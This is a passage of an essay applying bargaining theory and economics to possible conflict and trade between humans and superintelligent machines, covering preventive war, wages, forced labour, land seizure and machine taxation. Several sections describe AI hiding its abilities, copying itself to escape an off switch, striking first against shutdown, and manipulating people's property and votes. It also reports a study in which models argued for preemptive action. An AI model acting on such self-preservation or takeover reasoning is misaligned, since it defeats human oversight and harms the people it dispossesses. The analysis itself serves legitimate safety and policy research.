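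Humans might fight over a much smaller loss of power than the total loss in this example. With the same costs, suppose the machines' chance of winning is about to rise permanently from 50 per cent to some higher figure. If the machines will drive the hardest bargain they can next year, humans should fight now if the new figure is above about 57 per cent. If the machines will instead settle for no more than a war would bring them, humans should fight only if it is above about 77 per cent. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the amount one side could get by force rises, in a single step, by more than peace would save. If the change is slower, the sides have time to adjust their terms, and humans can lose power year after year without ever having good reason to fight.

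Agar is right that exponential growth threatens a compact, but the threat is greatest while the two sides are close to equal, before the machines are superintelligent in any strong sense. Suppose that the two sides start equal, human strength stays the same, machine strength doubles every year, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. The machines' chance of winning then rises from 50 per cent to 67, 80, 89 and 94. The yearly jumps are biggest around the point of equality and shrink afterwards because humans have less chance of winning left to lose. A compact that survived the years around equality could be very stable, on terms close to the share of 0.011.

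### Why humans might strike first

In this example, humans attack preventively, while they still have a chance of winning. They could bomb data centres, or just cut off the power and delete the models. Half the time they would lose and have nothing. If they won, they might have destroyed machines that would have kept the agreement. The attack would also have killed people if the machines were conscious uploads.

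A machine that expects humans to shut it down has reason to hide its abilities, copy itself elsewhere or attack first, even if it would otherwise have been content to share. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a simple game in which human authorities either trust an AI or try to stop it, while the AI either stays peaceful or seizes control. The game has one equilibrium in which neither side attacks and another in which both attack because each expects the other to.

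An advantage to surprise makes peace harder still. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Repeated dealings, which often teach people to cooperate, do not help here because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. No truce can hold by itself if striking first, rather than second, improves a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what is at stake. If surprise would raise the machines' chance from 40 per cent to 70, a truce could hold by itself only if those costs came to at least 30 per cent of what is at stake.

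Fearon doubts that surprise alone causes many wars, since European leaders had the same weapons during years of peace before 1914. He thinks the advantage of surprise more often makes other quarrels harder to settle. But that advantage might be larger than any army had in 1914 if an AI could disable its opponents in minutes, or if humans could switch it off without warning.

Current AI models readily produce this sort of reasoning. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), researchers had frontier models play rival states in simulated nuclear crises. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. This is weak evidence about what an AI would do to protect itself, because the researchers designed these games to test for such reasoning, and one model cited the scenario's own warning that its opportunity might not come again.

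Humans may fail to act at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states probably wouldn't launch a preventive war over superintelligence, because policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It also seems unlikely that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. These points concern war between states, but the same complacency would make humans less likely to attack machines. It might also lead people to waste the years when their bargaining position is strongest.

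### Goldstein on war between humans and AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies this theory to AI systems that have goals conflicting with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human levels of power. He gives three reasons to expect their power to grow quickly: AI models improve predictably with more data and computing, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems will increasingly help build better ones. The sudden gains worry him most because they leave little time to renegotiate.

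Goldstein also describes disputes over sources of power. An AI that accepts an off switch will be weaker in every later argument with the people who control it, and a limited right to improve itself would make it somewhat stronger. He sees no obvious compromise in such cases.

Powell's analysis gives some reason to think compromise is possible. The two sides can keep making concessions without fighting if each concession shifts power only slightly, but a concession that shifts it a lot risks a fight. Humans might therefore be able to hand over control of data centres one at a time. An off switch seems harder to hand over in parts, because an AI that can keep one copy of itself running somewhere has largely escaped it.

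War can also start because the sides disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning the whole resource, but would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of it by fighting, each will demand at least 70 per cent, and no division can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because nobody can turn an AI's test scores into its odds of military victory. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so see nothing to bargain about.

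He thinks the two sides would struggle to limit a war if one began. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities because both had cities to lose. An AI might have no civilians or territory at similar risk, and its data centres might be in human cities.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, trading with AI systems and giving them legal rights, and perhaps even a territory such as Antarctica. He limits these proposals to AI of roughly human power because, he says, bargaining theory does not apply when the gap in power is like that between people and the ants whose hills they step on. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, the forum post that introduced the paper, similarly objects that working out how to negotiate with humans would be a small part of what ants need to do to survive. Goldstein's proposals therefore suit the years before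 superintelligence better than the world Agar describes, although a settlement reached in those years might shape what came later.

### What might hold a deal together

The simplest remedy is to stop the balance of power from shifting. If the machines' chance of winning stayed at 50 per cent, the equal split would hold, and the machines would gain from the limit too, getting 5 instead of 4. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away or limit its new strength to avoid an attack. European powers once expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by convincing its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to trample them.

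A cap on machine power would have to bind every capable machine, and people would need a way to check that it did. Goldstein describes how hard it is to measure AI abilities, which counts against his proposal. Efficiency gains might also make a machine much stronger without adding any chips that an inspector could find. The cap would work best if machine progress were already slowing for technical reasons, but then Kurzweil's assumption of accelerating growth would be false.

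Machines might instead bind themselves to an agreement early, while humans still had something to bargain with. Software may be better than people at making binding commitments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could commit not to build systems above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, as long as others did the same. According to the paper, the most useful commitment devices in the near term are likely to be software, such as smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically). A smart contract could pay Ruth for her water every month, but it could not stop a robot from diverting her river. The agreement would also have to bind any more powerful machine that the first one built.

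*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the power to make binding promises also enables extortion, because a machine that can commit itself to paying can commit itself to carrying out a threat. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that agents might cooperate at the expense of humans who are less able to use the same technology.

Inspecting a machine's goals might not make an agreement last, because the two sides in Fearon's model fight even though each knows what the other wants. Inspection would solve the commitment problem only if it showed that the machine would keep its promises even when it could safely break them. No politician can prove this about himself, but a machine might be able to if people could read its goals reliably, which they cannot yet do. People would also have to keep checking, because the machine's goals could change. Agar expects radical enhancement to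 change what minds care about. Mohseni finds that if AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, an AI population stays well disposed to humans only while something reliably penalises those variants.

A third party could enforce the deal, as a sheriff could for the gunslingers. Probably only other machines would be strong enough to do this, and they might or might not have reasons of their own to uphold the law.

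Another possibility is to give people a stake in the machines' success, such as shares in the companies that run them. If a war would wipe out their investments and so cost them more than 4 instead of 1, fighting would be worth less than 1, and humans would do better to keep the peace. But the shares would remove humans' reason to strike first without giving the machines any reason to keep paying, and the machines could still cancel the shares the following year.

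Trade could give the machines a reason to keep an agreement. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that if AI systems could own property and make contracts, humans and AIs could both benefit from repeated trade, and each would lose something if it ended. But Mohseni notes that they set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. In Mohseni's model, humans have leverage either because they can damage the AI or because it depends on what they supply. If the machines grow strong enough to make that damage negligible, humans can bargain only with whatever the machines still need from them.

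## What do biological humans have that a superintelligent machine could use?

What machines need from people will change as machines spread. Early on, nearly everything a machine can reach is on Earth, where people own it, live on it or know how to run it. Later, machines have power plants and factories across the solar system, and Earth is a tiny part of what they can use.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

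People can offer their work, and the economic principle of comparative advantage seems to show that machines would always want some of it. Under this principle, which goes back to David Ricardo, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in how much of one thing they give up to make another.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can either design 1,000 circuits or use its robots to pick 100 crates of apples, while Ruth can either design two circuits or pick one crate. The machine gives up ten circuits for each crate it picks, and Ruth gives up only two. If she trades it crates for six circuits each, both gain. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe the same hope in terms of ants. Even a mind as far above us as we are above ants would have other uses for its time, so it might find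 some exchange with us worthwhile.

The gain may be very small, though. Ruth picks eight crates in an eight-hour day, and the machine will give at most ten circuits for each, so her day's work is worth at most 80 circuits. The machine can design that many in five minutes. If negotiating with her and checking the crates would take it longer than that, it will not trade with her.

The 80 circuits also need not be enough to keep Ruth alive. If a machine could earn 200 circuits from the land and energy that grow her daily food, nobody would sell her the food for less, and she could starve while working full time at the best wage on offer. Better robots would make this worse. If the machine learned to pick 1,000 crates an hour, it would give up only one circuit per crate, and the two should swap jobs. Ruth would still gain from trading, but her day's work would be worth at most 16 circuits.

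Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same point about wages in general. Comparative advantage shows that both sides do better with trade than without it, but the wage can still be too low to buy food. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, adds in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. It leaves out whether the resources that keep a worker alive would be worth more to somebody else.

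### Where wages would settle

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what people would earn if machines could do every job, given enough computing power, and if computing power kept growing. A worker is then worth the computing power she saves. Let *C* be the computing power needed to replace her in the most demanding work she can do, and let *A* be the value of what one unit of computing power can produce. Her wage can be no higher than

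*A* × *C*.

If a chip that costs $2 a day to run can do Ruth's job, no employer will pay her more than $2 a day for long. Her wage does not fall to zero, because having her do the job frees the chip for other uses.

Restrepo explains why machines would not leave essential jobs to humans and specialise in the rest. If machines did everything except grow food, for example, their own output would keep rising while the supply of food stayed fixed, and food would become so scarce that machines would do better to farm as well. He calls this kind of work a bottleneck because the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Machines might never take over other work, such as hospitality or live performance, but it would still pay less than automating it would cost. These jobs also depend on customers who want a human to do them, and there might not be many in an economy where machines did most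 of the buying.

The share of income that goes to workers also shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher figure for brains, eight billion people would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. In the early period, though, human brainpower is still abundant compared with computing capacity. Restrepo puts the world's present capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, which matches only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. However, a machine may need much less than a whole brain's worth of computing to do a particular job.

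Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and carry on as they do now, so the new economy must offer them at least as much in total. But this argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, people in the zone have to bid against the machines for it. Restrepo thinks machines would ease the shortage by expanding the supply of both.

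Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run. He expects new technology to raise wages for some years, perhaps for long after AGI arrives, but technology has physical limits and the supply of land is fixed. In his model, output depends on labour, capital and land. Suppose land accounts for a tenth of output, and both capital and labour (which now includes machines) grow a thousandfold. Wages then fall by half unless technology improves enough to compensate. In a purely human economy, the fall would stop at subsistence, because starvation would reduce the number of workers. Machines can keep working for less, so the floor becomes the cost of running a machine. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

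### The working horse

Horses have already been through something like this. In a passage reproduced on The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, the economic historian Gregory Clark points out that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage by then, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled carriages. The internal combustion engine then replaced them so quickly that fewer than two million were left by 1924. Clark says there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

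The American decline was steeper. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as quoted on the blog Afflictor, puts the horse population at about 26 million in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many of the horses to meatpackers, who turned them into dog food, leather and glue.

One reply to the comparison with horses is that people have been through several waves of automation and horses only one. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* observes that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. That record is encouraging about machines that can do some jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that can do every job, including any new ones. The LessWrong post *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that we still keep some horses for entertainment, but that no economic law ensures there are as many jobs as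 people who want them.

Horses were also property, unlike people, and their owners could sell them for meat once they stopped earning their keep. As long as somebody enforces the law, people can own land, live on savings and vote to tax the machines that replace them, none of which horses could do. The fate of horses is therefore a poor guide to what happens to workers, though it is a good guide to what happens to the value of their labour.

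### When forced labour would pay

A machine might consider forcing people to work instead of paying them. Forced labour pays only if

value of the work > subsistence cost + cost of guarding.

Subsistence cost is whatever it takes to keep one person alive and able to work. Suppose a captive produces $30 worth of goods a day, has a subsistence cost of $10, and costs $5 to guard. The captor keeps $15. If a machine could do the same work for $2 a day, the captive's labour would save the captor only $2 and still cost $15, so forcing the person to work would lose $13 a day.

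The economist Evsey Domar used much the same reasoning in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), a well-known paper on why slavery comes and goes. He started from a puzzle about Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 but were serfs a hundred years later. Moscow was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers in land, which they expected peasants to farm for them. But peasants were moving to better soil that Moscow had conquered along the Volga. With so much land available, a landowner had to pay a hired man as much as the man could make on his own farm, which left the landowner nothing. The soldiers needed to own peasants more than they needed land, so the government took away the peasants' right to leave.

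Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together. He also explains when an owner will free his slaves. Let *P*f and *P*s be what a free worker and a slave produce, *W*f the free worker's wage, and *W*s the cost of keeping the slave, with supervision included. The owner frees his slaves only if

*P*f − *P*s > *W*f − *W*s.

Free workers are worth hiring in place of captives only if they produce enough extra to cover their extra cost. Suppose a free worker produces $36 a day because he works more willingly, but his wage is $28. Hiring him leaves the owner $8, while the captive in the earlier example leaves $15, so the owner keeps his captive. If population growth pushes wages down to $10, the free worker costs less than the captive, and Domar says owning people then becomes "pointless".

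Historians have objected that scarce labour sometimes helped workers instead. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes the argument that serfdom declined after the Black Death because so many holdings stood empty that peasants could easily leave for somewhere better. Domar acknowledged this case but could explain it only by politics, suggesting that English landowners were too divided to act together. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* later supported him for Bohemia. Across 11,349 serf villages there in 1757, more land per worker led to more coercion, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful.

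These cases suggest when machines might want to force people to work. The danger would be greatest if machines gained control while they still had too few robots to run mines, repair power lines or build chip factories, because human labor would then be scarce and valuable. If several machines competed for workers, people might do as well as English peasants did after the plague. But if one machine controlled everything, or the machines agreed not to compete, people would have no better alternative.

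The dangerous period might be short. Suppose robots could do a day's work for $30 when machines took control, and that this cost halved every two years. Forced labour that cost $15 a day would stop being profitable after two years. Using cameras and drones to cut the cost of guarding to almost nothing would extend the period by only about 14 months, because a captive would still cost $10 a day to keep.

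Cheap food might prolong the period when forced labor is profitable. If machines could feed and guard a person for $1 a day and her work was worth $2, forcing her to work would pay again. But the energy that feeds her could run a machine instead. Barnett notes that an AI running on hardware no more efficient than a brain would still get more done with the same energy, because people tire and lose concentration. So machines should eventually cost less than even the cheapest captive.

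Exploitation of labour is mainly a danger in the early period, when a machine might coerce people or use their poverty to hire them on very bad terms. Once machines can do the same work for less than it costs to feed a person, they have little to gain from people's labour, and neglect becomes the greater danger. Similarly, a commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, says that workers who barely earn enough to live have almost nothing left to give an employer, so there is little point in trying to get more out of them.

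### Land and energy

Land, unlike a worker, does not need to be fed, and a machine may want it even if it has no use for the person who lives there. Yudkowsky makes this point in the MIRI essay with the example of Native Americans. Comparative advantage did not imply that Europeans would get richer by trading peacefully with them than by taking their land, because their labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land was.

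The same comparison applies to Ruth. Suppose her apples are worth $2 a day to a machine, and solar panels on her orchard would earn it $50. The machine would rather have the land than the apples. It could rent the land from her for $30 a day, and both would gain. Whether it rents or seizes the land depends on what seizing it would cost.

In the early period, humans would control much of what machines could use. Data centres need electricity, cooling water and land, and farms occupy roughly a third of Earth's land. A machine that left people all their land and electricity would give up many of the resources it could reach.

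In the later period, it would be giving up almost nothing. Earth catches sunlight over a disc with the planet's own radius, *r*, which is about 6.37 million metres. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere whose radius is our distance from the Sun, *d*, about 149.6 billion metres. The share that Earth catches is therefore

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. A machine that could collect all the Sun's light would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving Earth's share alone.

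Some people therefore expect superintelligent machines to leave us in peace. Yudkowsky's essay is a reply to them. He imagines machines building a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure around the Sun that captures all its light. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy they collect by 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that isn't a reason for him to send it to you. He might spend it on something he wanted, but we can infer almost nothing from his wealth about whether he wants a particular thing. Likewise, a machine that left the gap would have slightly less energy for its goals, so it would need some reason to leave it.

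People could give the machines a reason to leave them sunlight by paying for it, but only if they used the light to make something worth more to the machines than anything the machines could make with it themselves. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth $77 to him, he would not pay that much if he could buy the same one for less elsewhere.

This is a good reply to the claim that the size of the solar system is enough to keep us safe, but it does not show that machines would take the light. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, it assumes that at least one superintelligent machine would want all the energy it could get, instead of stopping after a few gigawatts. He thinks this is likely because companies make more money from AI that works hard at difficult problems, and because even a machine that avoided effort might build a harder-working one to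 do its work. These are reasons to expect ambitious machines, but an ambitious goal might not need the last billionth of the Sun's output. Even a very weak concern for people could also be enough for a machine to leave us that light, since it would give up so little energy.

Keeping people alive would take a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of that sunlight. Even if farming wasted 99 per cent of the light that fell on the crops, growing everyone's food would take about one part in 2,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth.

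Machines would most likely wrong people by taking their resources. The motive is strongest in the early period, when people's land and power stations are a large share of the resources within reach. Distant resources will not protect people much if machines need Earth's resources first to reach them. In the later period the motive is much weaker, but taking people's sunlight would also be easier.

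### Matter

Machines are unlikely to want people for the material in their bodies. Eight billion people weigh roughly 500 million tonnes, less than one part in 10 trillion of Earth's mass, and they consist mostly of oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, which a machine could get from air and seawater. The meatpackers used dead horses because they were the cheapest source of leather and glue, but machines could probably find a better source for anything in a human body.

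The planet itself is a more plausible target, because its rock and metal could become computers and solar collectors. *On Eating the Sun*, another forum post, notes that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us, and Earth has about three millionths as much. But lifting a kilogram off the Sun takes about 3,000 times as much energy as lifting one off Earth, so Earth is a more attractive source of material than its mass suggests. The Moon and the asteroids would be easier still to mine, because their gravity is weaker and nobody lives there.

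Machines that took Earth apart would be taking the property of everyone on it, and nobody would survive unless the machines moved them first. This danger belongs to the later period, because dismantling a planet would require industry on an enormous scale. Machines would have the most reason to do it if they had already used the material that was easier to get, or if they were in a hurry.

### Signatures and votes

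In the early period, a machine that wants Ruth's river may need her consent more than her work. As long as courts and police enforce the law, nobody can build on her land or buy her company without her agreement. If Restrepo is right that nearly all income will eventually go to whoever owns the computing power, legal title to some of that computing power would be the most valuable thing a biological human could have.

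*Superintelligence 18* suggests that biological humans would do quite well if they had some investments and nobody stole their property or "artfully" manoeuvred it away from them. A superintelligent machine would be well suited to such manoeuvring. It might understand Ruth's debts, fears and family quarrels better than she does, and use them to buy her river for a tenth of its value without breaking any law. That would be exploitation, because the machine would be using her weakness to profit from a deal she agreed to.

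Votes could be worth even more than property. Suppose a referendum will decide whether to tax machines by $100 billion a year, and five million votes would change the result. A machine that had to pay the tax could spend up to $20,000 a vote to defeat it and recover the money within a year. It would prefer to persuade or frighten voters if that cost less.

If machines could vote and every copy had its own vote, they could soon outnumber biological humans and would have no need to win them over. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson expects that the rule of one man, one vote might need substantial changes once minds can copy themselves. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposes giving each family of copies a single vote, which would keep human votes valuable and so worth manipulating.

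A person's signature or vote is useful to machines only while the machines have to abide by contracts and elections. Once they can ignore the courts, they no longer have a reason to cheat a landowner out of her river, because they can take it.

### Knowledge and living brains

People know many things that nobody has written down. Ruth knows which of her trees fruit late and what her pump sounds like before it fails. A machine that wanted to run the orchard would have good reason to learn this from her, but would need to learn it only once. After recording her work for a few seasons, it could share what it had learned with every other machine, and Ruth would have nothing left to teach. The machine might exploit her at the start, by paying her very little for knowledge that would earn it a great deal, and neglect her afterwards.

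A person's brain could be worth more to a machine than anything she can explain, because uploading could copy skills she can't describe. Hanson compares it to moving a program onto a new kind of computer without understanding how it works. If building AI from scratch turned out to be harder than scanning brains, living brains would be the only source of machines with human skills. AI built from scratch will probably come first, which makes brains less valuable as a source of labour, but a machine might still want some of them to study how human minds work.

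Copying would also make forced labour more profitable. Hanson warns that pirates who stole one copy of an upload could duplicate it millions of times and torture the duplicates into working for them. A copy needs no food and cannot leave the computer it runs on. If each copy costs $1 a day to run and does work worth $2, a million copies would earn their owner a profit of $1 million a day. The profit would disappear once a built AI could do the same work for less than $1.

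Most people's brains would not be in much demand. Hanson thinks that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs, because employers would keep copying the most capable people who would work for low pay. If so, machines would not need to scan everyone else for their labour. Scanning the few people they did want without consent would be forced uploading, and the copies would be the ones exploited. People who upload willingly put their minds in a computer, where others can steal and copy them. People who stay biological avoid that risk for as long as machines accept their refusal.

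## When would taking from humans pay better than trading with them?

A machine that wants the water in Ruth's river can buy it or take it. The economist Henry Thompson examines this choice in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (November 2025, revised June 2026). He assumes that the machine gives human welfare no weight, wants as many resources as it can get, and gets them by whichever method uses up the fewest. In his example, the machine makes paperclips and wants zinc, which people own. In the Marginal Revolution post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), an economics blogger complained that people who predict an AI catastrophe still had not produced serious models of one, and shared Thompson's paper as a contribution.

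Thompson works through four cases, and humans are weaker in each than in the one before.

### Theft that humans can punish

In the first case, governments are still strong enough to punish the machine. The machine decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans decide whether to punish it with a fine, a cap on its computing power or the loss of its internet access. The machine does best if it steals and goes unpunished, but it would rather buy than steal and be punished. So it buys if it expects punishment, which it should expect only if punishing the theft would leave humans better off than tolerating it.

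If a theft would cost people $50 million, and recovering the zinc and punishing the machine would cost $20 million, people would respond to the theft, so the machine buys the zinc instead. If punishing the machine would cost $80 million, perhaps because hospitals rely on it, people would tolerate the theft, so the machine steals. Thompson compares these tolerated thefts to the crimes that every society lives with because stopping them all would be too expensive.

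A machine could still get away with taking a little water from each of a million landowners, because none of them would sue alone if a lawyer cost more than the water was worth. The landowners could sue together, or punish the first theft at a loss to discourage the next one, but Thompson's game has only one round, so it doesn't include punishment as a deterrent.

### Rival machines

In the second case, no government can punish the machines, but there are several machines, each able to take freely only within its own territory, and people can move between territories. A machine that takes everything gains a lot once, but then part of the population leaves for a rival that takes less. It may therefore do better to "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

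Thompson assumes that the machine always gets more by skimming than by paying the market price, so once nobody can punish it, it never buys anything and only has to decide how much to take.

Being able to leave is most useful to people who can take their wealth with them. A translator could work as well in another territory, but Ruth cannot take her river, and a machine that wanted only the river would prefer that she left. Moving also helps only if a rival machine would treat people better, so it achieves nothing if the machines agree to take the same amount everywhere.

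### A machine that taxes

In the third case, one machine, or several acting together, rules everybody, and nobody can escape. Thompson's model for this case comes from *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), in which the economist Mancur Olson tried to explain why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer a warlord to ordinary bandits. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily, but he also drove out roving bandits such as White Wolf. Roving bandits take everything and leave, so their victims have little reason to produce more. A "stationary bandit" who expects to rule for years can collect more in total by taking only part of what people make. He will also protect them from other thieves, and even pay for public works if these raise enough extra tax.

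Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, but the ruler still takes as much as he can. Suppose people would produce 100 without any tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces their output by 1. The ruler collects the most at a rate of 50 per cent. People then produce 50, the ruler takes 25, and they keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax.

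Thompson asks when a machine would prefer to tax people in this way instead of seizing everything at once. Let

- *S* be what it gets in the first period if it seizes everything,
- *s* be what it gets in each later period after a seizure,
- *T* be what it gets in every period if it taxes, and
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, be its patience, measured by the same discount factor as in the earlier example of war.

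As before, dividing a steady income by 1 − δ gives its total value, so taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ) and seizing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The machine does at least as well by taxing if

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is how much more the machine would get immediately by seizing than by trading. The left-hand side is how much less it would get after a seizure, discounted because that loss comes later.

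Suppose seizing everything would bring in 100 now and 5 in each later period, because people who have lost everything produce very little, while a tax would bring in 30 every period. Taxing is worth at least as much as seizing if 95δ is at least 70, which means a discount factor δ of at least about 0.74. For a machine with a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and seizing 145, so it taxes. With a δ of 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and seizing 105, so it seizes.

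Thompson counts taxation as an escape from catastrophe, which it is compared with losing everything. But he also says that taxing is a kind of theft, since people get nothing in return, and he applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient slave-owning machine would feed, educate and heal its slaves if they produced more that way. Such a machine avoids ruining people, but it exploits them in the full sense, roughly as Agar feared, because it keeps them productive in order to take what they produce.

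### How patient would a machine be?

Thompson expects superintelligent machines to be very patient, because software with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He also warns against trying to make AI safe by building systems that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power. If such a system became powerful anyway, it would have more reason to grab everything at once.

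But a machine that could live forever might expect to lose power soon. Olson points out that a ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. He thinks this gave subjects a selfish reason to want their king to live long. Suppose a machine cares equally about every year, but has a 30 per cent chance each year of losing its position to a rival or a newer model. It should count next year's tax at only 0.7 of its value, which is below the 0.74 it would need in the example.

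Fast growth also favours taking over trading. If the machine can invest what it seizes at a return of more than about 36 per cent a year, it does better to take the zinc now than to collect tax later. If its resources double every year, its δ is 0.5. Agar's warning assumes that machines will improve at an accelerating rate, so returns like these are quite possible in the years he is worried about. Both calculations use Thompson's condition, though he does not make them himself.

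Real rulers may not calculate like this. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted Olson's theory because stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximisers. A machine might calculate better than they did, and Thompson argues that avoiding waste helps with almost any goal. But taxing people is only one way for a paperclip-maximising machine to get zinc, so it would not necessarily maximise the tax it got from them.

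Thompson adds that the machine might limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate, so that people would feel safe enough to produce more. Olson points out that an absolute ruler's subjects could never fully believe such a promise. The ruler has the same commitment problem as a rising power.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the machine has only one chance to take anything. This might happen if many machines had claims on the same people and none expected to keep its claim for long. People can protect themselves by making only what they need to live on. The machine cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced, so it has to pay for it in advance. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

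The machine pays in advance if

β*E* ≥ *I*,

where *E* is what it gains from the trade, β is how much it values a gain that arrives after the wait, and *I* is what it gains by ignoring people and doing something else. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, β has to be at least 0.8. A less patient machine leaves people alone, and they stay at subsistence. This is the only one of the three cases without punishment in which the machine ever buys anything.

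The model leaves out some ways round this defence. Thompson's game ends when people deliver the goods, but a machine that nobody can punish might then take back what it gave in exchange. Ruth would be safest if it gave her something she used up straight away, such as her heart drug. The machine in the game can also only steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, whereas a real one might threaten to hurt them until they produced more. And withholding work protects only things that people have yet to make, so it wouldn't stop the machine from taking Ruth's river, which flows whether or not she works.

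### If the machine can use the land better

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the machine, they cannot escape it, and the machine is impatient. He calls the conditions under which an acquisitive machine holds back from taking everything "surprisingly weak".

This conclusion relies on Thompson's assumption that *T* is greater than *s*, meaning that taxing people brings in more each period than what is left after robbing them. The assumption is reasonable if the machine wants things that people make, because people who expect to lose everything stop making them. Thompson defends it with comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligent machine would have better things to do than produce zinc.

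If the machine wants land, though, *s* is whatever it can earn by using the land itself. Ruth's apples were worth $2 a day to a machine, and solar panels on her orchard would earn it $50 a day. A tax on the orchard could not raise that much, because the orchard produces only $2 worth of apples a day.

Suppose *S* and *T* are still 100 and 30, but *s* rises from 5 to 40 because the machine uses the land better than its owners did. The condition for taxing is now 60δ ≥ 70, so δ would have to be at least 1.17. Since δ is always below 1, the machine seizes the land however patient it is. The same is true whenever seizing brings in more than taxing both now and later.

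Patience can even make seizure more likely. Suppose the machine could tax the owners for 30 a year, starting now, or spend 100 in the first year to remove them and install the panels, then earn 40 a year. With a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and seizing 260, so it taxes. With a δ of 0.95, taxing is worth 600 and seizing 660, so it takes the land, because it gives more weight to the higher income in later years.

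Thompson's model implies, though he does not report this as a finding, that even a patient machine could bring about the worst outcome if people own something it could use better than they do. Land and energy fit that description in the long run, if machines eventually do any job for less than it costs to feed a person. Thompson's argument is more reassuring about the early period, when machines still need people to run mines and factories.

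The machine could take the orchard without killing anyone and go on taxing whatever Ruth produced somewhere else. But if every piece of land she could live on was worth more to machines without her, the machine would have no selfish reason to leave her a place to live.

Thompson also considers a machine that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting their air. People could pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would have to offer something that the machine valued more than what it would lose by stopping, and that it could not take for itself. People are unlikely to have such a thing to offer a machine that wants nothing from them.

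### Would legal rights for AI make trade pay better?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. They want to make trade a better option than taking before machines become much more powerful than humans. Like Goldstein's proposals for avoiding war, this one is mainly for AI of roughly human power.

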